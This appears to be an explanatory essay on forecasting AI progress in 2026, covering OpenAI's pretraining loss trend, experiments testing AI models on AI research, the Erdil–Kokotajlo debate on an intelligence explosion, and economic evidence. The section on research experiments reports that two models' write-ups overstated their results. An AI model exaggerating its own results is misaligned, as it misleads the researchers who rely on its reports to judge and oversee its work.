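A lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI measured loss on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not trained on. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the models' typical probability for the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

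Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record of the loss, which fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the lines.

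This acceleration looks large in good part because progress was slow before it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. From GPT-3.5 to the mathematics model, the loss fell by 0.23 in roughly four years, or about 0.06 a year. The recent rate is less than three times that average.

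gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI was catching up. The company had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and in early 2026 it may have fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. If so, the fast rate could end when OpenAI has used up the delayed improvements. Anthropic's record provides a partial check. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss curve on 4 December, and Techkoll reports that METR sees a faster fall in 2026 there too, though less clearly. A problem that only OpenAI had can't explain that.

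It is also unclear how much a faster fall in loss matters. Techkoll reports that two broad indices of AI capabilities, from Epoch AI and METR, show no matching acceleration. METR suggests this may be because models also differ in how well they use a long written answer, which affects benchmark scores but not the loss. The loss record is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but much weaker evidence that its models' overall abilities grew seven times as fast.

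Pachocki also makes a version of Patel's argument. He writes that an avalanche of advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which he also expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months at the recent rate, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate. But Pachocki says he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be, so his forecast gives no reason to expect any particular milestone.

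### When AI tried to do the research

Two experiments in 2026 tested AI on research directly, and both gave less encouraging results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they knew of the human method.

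In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

These are small experiments, with one training method and two research questions. Individual failures would also be unsurprising if AI research is like mathematics, where most of OpenAI's October attempts failed. A company that can make thousands of attempts needs only a few to succeed. But it has to recognize those few, and exaggerated write-ups make this harder than in mathematics, where a proof checker would catch the exaggeration.

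The experiments are compatible with METR's estimate for Anthropic, because AI can speed up research without being able to do all of it. Suppose engineering takes up half of a research project and AI makes that half instantaneous. The project then goes twice as fast, even if AI contributes nothing to the other half. In general, if AI removes a share s of the time, the speed-up is

1 / (1 − s)

Cutting the time research takes by 80% makes it five times as fast, and cutting it by 90% makes it ten times as fast. Most of the acceleration that Patel expects would therefore come from automating the last part of the work, which includes choosing good questions and judging results. AI did badly on this part in both experiments. Assuming that AI will soon do it well because it quickly became good at the engineering would be an example of Dreyfus's first-step fallacy.

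Companies had also improved on the models tested in both experiments by December. Such results can go out of date quickly. In mathematics, OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes within weeks of an unsuccessful attempt. The failures in the two experiments show that some widely known models were not yet good independent researchers in 2026, but those failures are poor evidence about the models of 2028.

### Erdil and Kokotajlo

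On 27 November Patel (2026) published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Patel summarizes their main disagreement as the chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%. In the conversation itself, Erdil gave 10% to 20% for the next three years.

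Erdil says he mainly doubts the "software-only singularity". This is the idea that AI could keep making itself much better with fixed computing power and roughly fixed real data, for long enough to fit something like ten years of progress into six months. He thinks the evidence is too weak to give this a high probability. Kokotajlo thinks the idea is more likely than not to be correct. He also thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not to come in 2027, and that current weaknesses, such as how much data AI needs to learn, will then disappear fairly quickly.

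The gap between 20% and 50% is smaller than it may seem. If an intelligence explosion requires automated AI research first, its probability is the probability of automation multiplied by the probability that an explosion then follows in time. The table shows what each person's second probability would have to be if they agreed on the first.

| Chance that AI research is automated in time | Chance of an explosion afterwards, for a total of 20% | Chance of an explosion afterwards, for a total of 50% |
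|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | 83% |
| 75% | 27% | 67% |
| 90% | 22% | 56% |

Erdil can therefore think AI research will probably be automated soon and still consider an explosion unlikely. His forecasts for 2027 are bold by most people's standards. He expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. His median date for full automation is 2040.

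Davidson also distinguishes automation from an explosion. He thinks METR's assessment is strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderate evidence for an explosion. He breaks the feedback loop into three stages: better AI does more research work, the extra work raises total research effort even with limited computing power, and the extra effort produces better AI.

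METR's findings made Davidson much more confident in the first stage and slightly more confident in the other two. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in its training computing power, which counts against the extreme view that extra research work is almost useless without such growth. But limited computing power could still cap progress at several times today's pace, and a twofold acceleration doesn't test this. Davidson concludes that it "could still go either way".

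In a simple model of the loop, each gain leads to a further gain r times as large. If r is less than 1, the gains add up to 1/(1 − r) times the first one. An r of 0.5 doubles the original gain and an r of 0.9 multiplies it by ten, but in both cases the further gains shrink toward zero. If r is 1 or more, the process continues until something else stops it. A fairly small disagreement about r can therefore lead to very different forecasts, and nobody has measured r well.

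In an earlier Dwarkesh Podcast interview, about two years after ChatGPT's release, Patel asked Erdil why the full automation of remote work would take another 30 years when AI had made so much progress in two. Erdil replied that many people have this intuition because they extrapolate trend lines. The 30 years in Patel's question would put automation in the 2050s, so Erdil seems to have moved his own date earlier since then, unless he meant something different by full automation. He still did not accept that fast progress in some fields means an explosion is likely.

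### Software releases and company profits

If any milestone might be near, milestones outside the AI companies are worth examining. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of AI's effect on programming. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Programmers still had to decide what to build and get it ready for users, and users had no more time than before to try new programs.

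Profits show even less change. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies that reported any effect of AI on their operating profit was flat at 37%. The effect may still have grown, because a company that gained a little in 2025 and a lot in 2026 would count the same in both years. But the flat share shows that the results in mathematics did not come with a similar jump across the economy.

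These figures are a good check on claims about what businesses will soon achieve with AI, but not on claims about what AI will soon be able to do, because companies can take years to reorganize around a new tool and many don't use the best models. When a reader who used AI at work every day told Patel that they saw nothing like the progress he described, he replied that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, including editing his videos, and that his argument requires only that it become very good at AI research. The economic figures therefore count mainly against arguments that extrapolate directly from AI's progress in mathematics to the rest of the economy.

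In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an article for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) gives a further reason not to rely on present uses. He thinks extrapolation works fairly well for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, but badly for tasks it can't do at all, because there is no trend to extend. He shows a table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could do in 2016. The table doesn't include answering questions, programming, mathematics or generating images, which were the most prominent abilities nine years later.

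Erdil mainly criticizes a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Erdil's simplified version of the calculation starts from findings that language models could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, and that automation would be worth the cost in 23% of those cases, or 4.6% of all tasks. Automating these tasks would save around 15% of their cost, equivalent to a productivity gain of about 17.6%, and 4.6% of that is roughly 0.8%. Erdil considers this estimate reasonable for language models somewhat better than those of the time, but it leaves out whatever AI becomes able to do in the next ten years, which he expects to account for most of the gains.

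For tasks that AI can't yet do, Erdil recommends starting from the human brain, which shows that a certain amount of computing power and experience is enough, given a good enough learning algorithm. That algorithm is the missing part. He assumes that finding it will take a total amount of computing between what people had already used (at most about 10³⁰ operations) and what evolution used (at most 10⁴⁵, by his estimate). With no better information, he treats each tenfold increase in that range as equally likely to succeed. He expected total computing to grow about a thousandfold by 2030, which would cover three of the 15 tenfold increases and give a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, but says the true figure should be significantly higher because engineers can make trade-offs that evolution could not.

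These percentages are very rough because the range is so wide, but they show that someone can take early human-level AI seriously without inferring anything from a recent surprise. Erdil published this estimate in March 2025, before AI had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad or solved any famous open problem.
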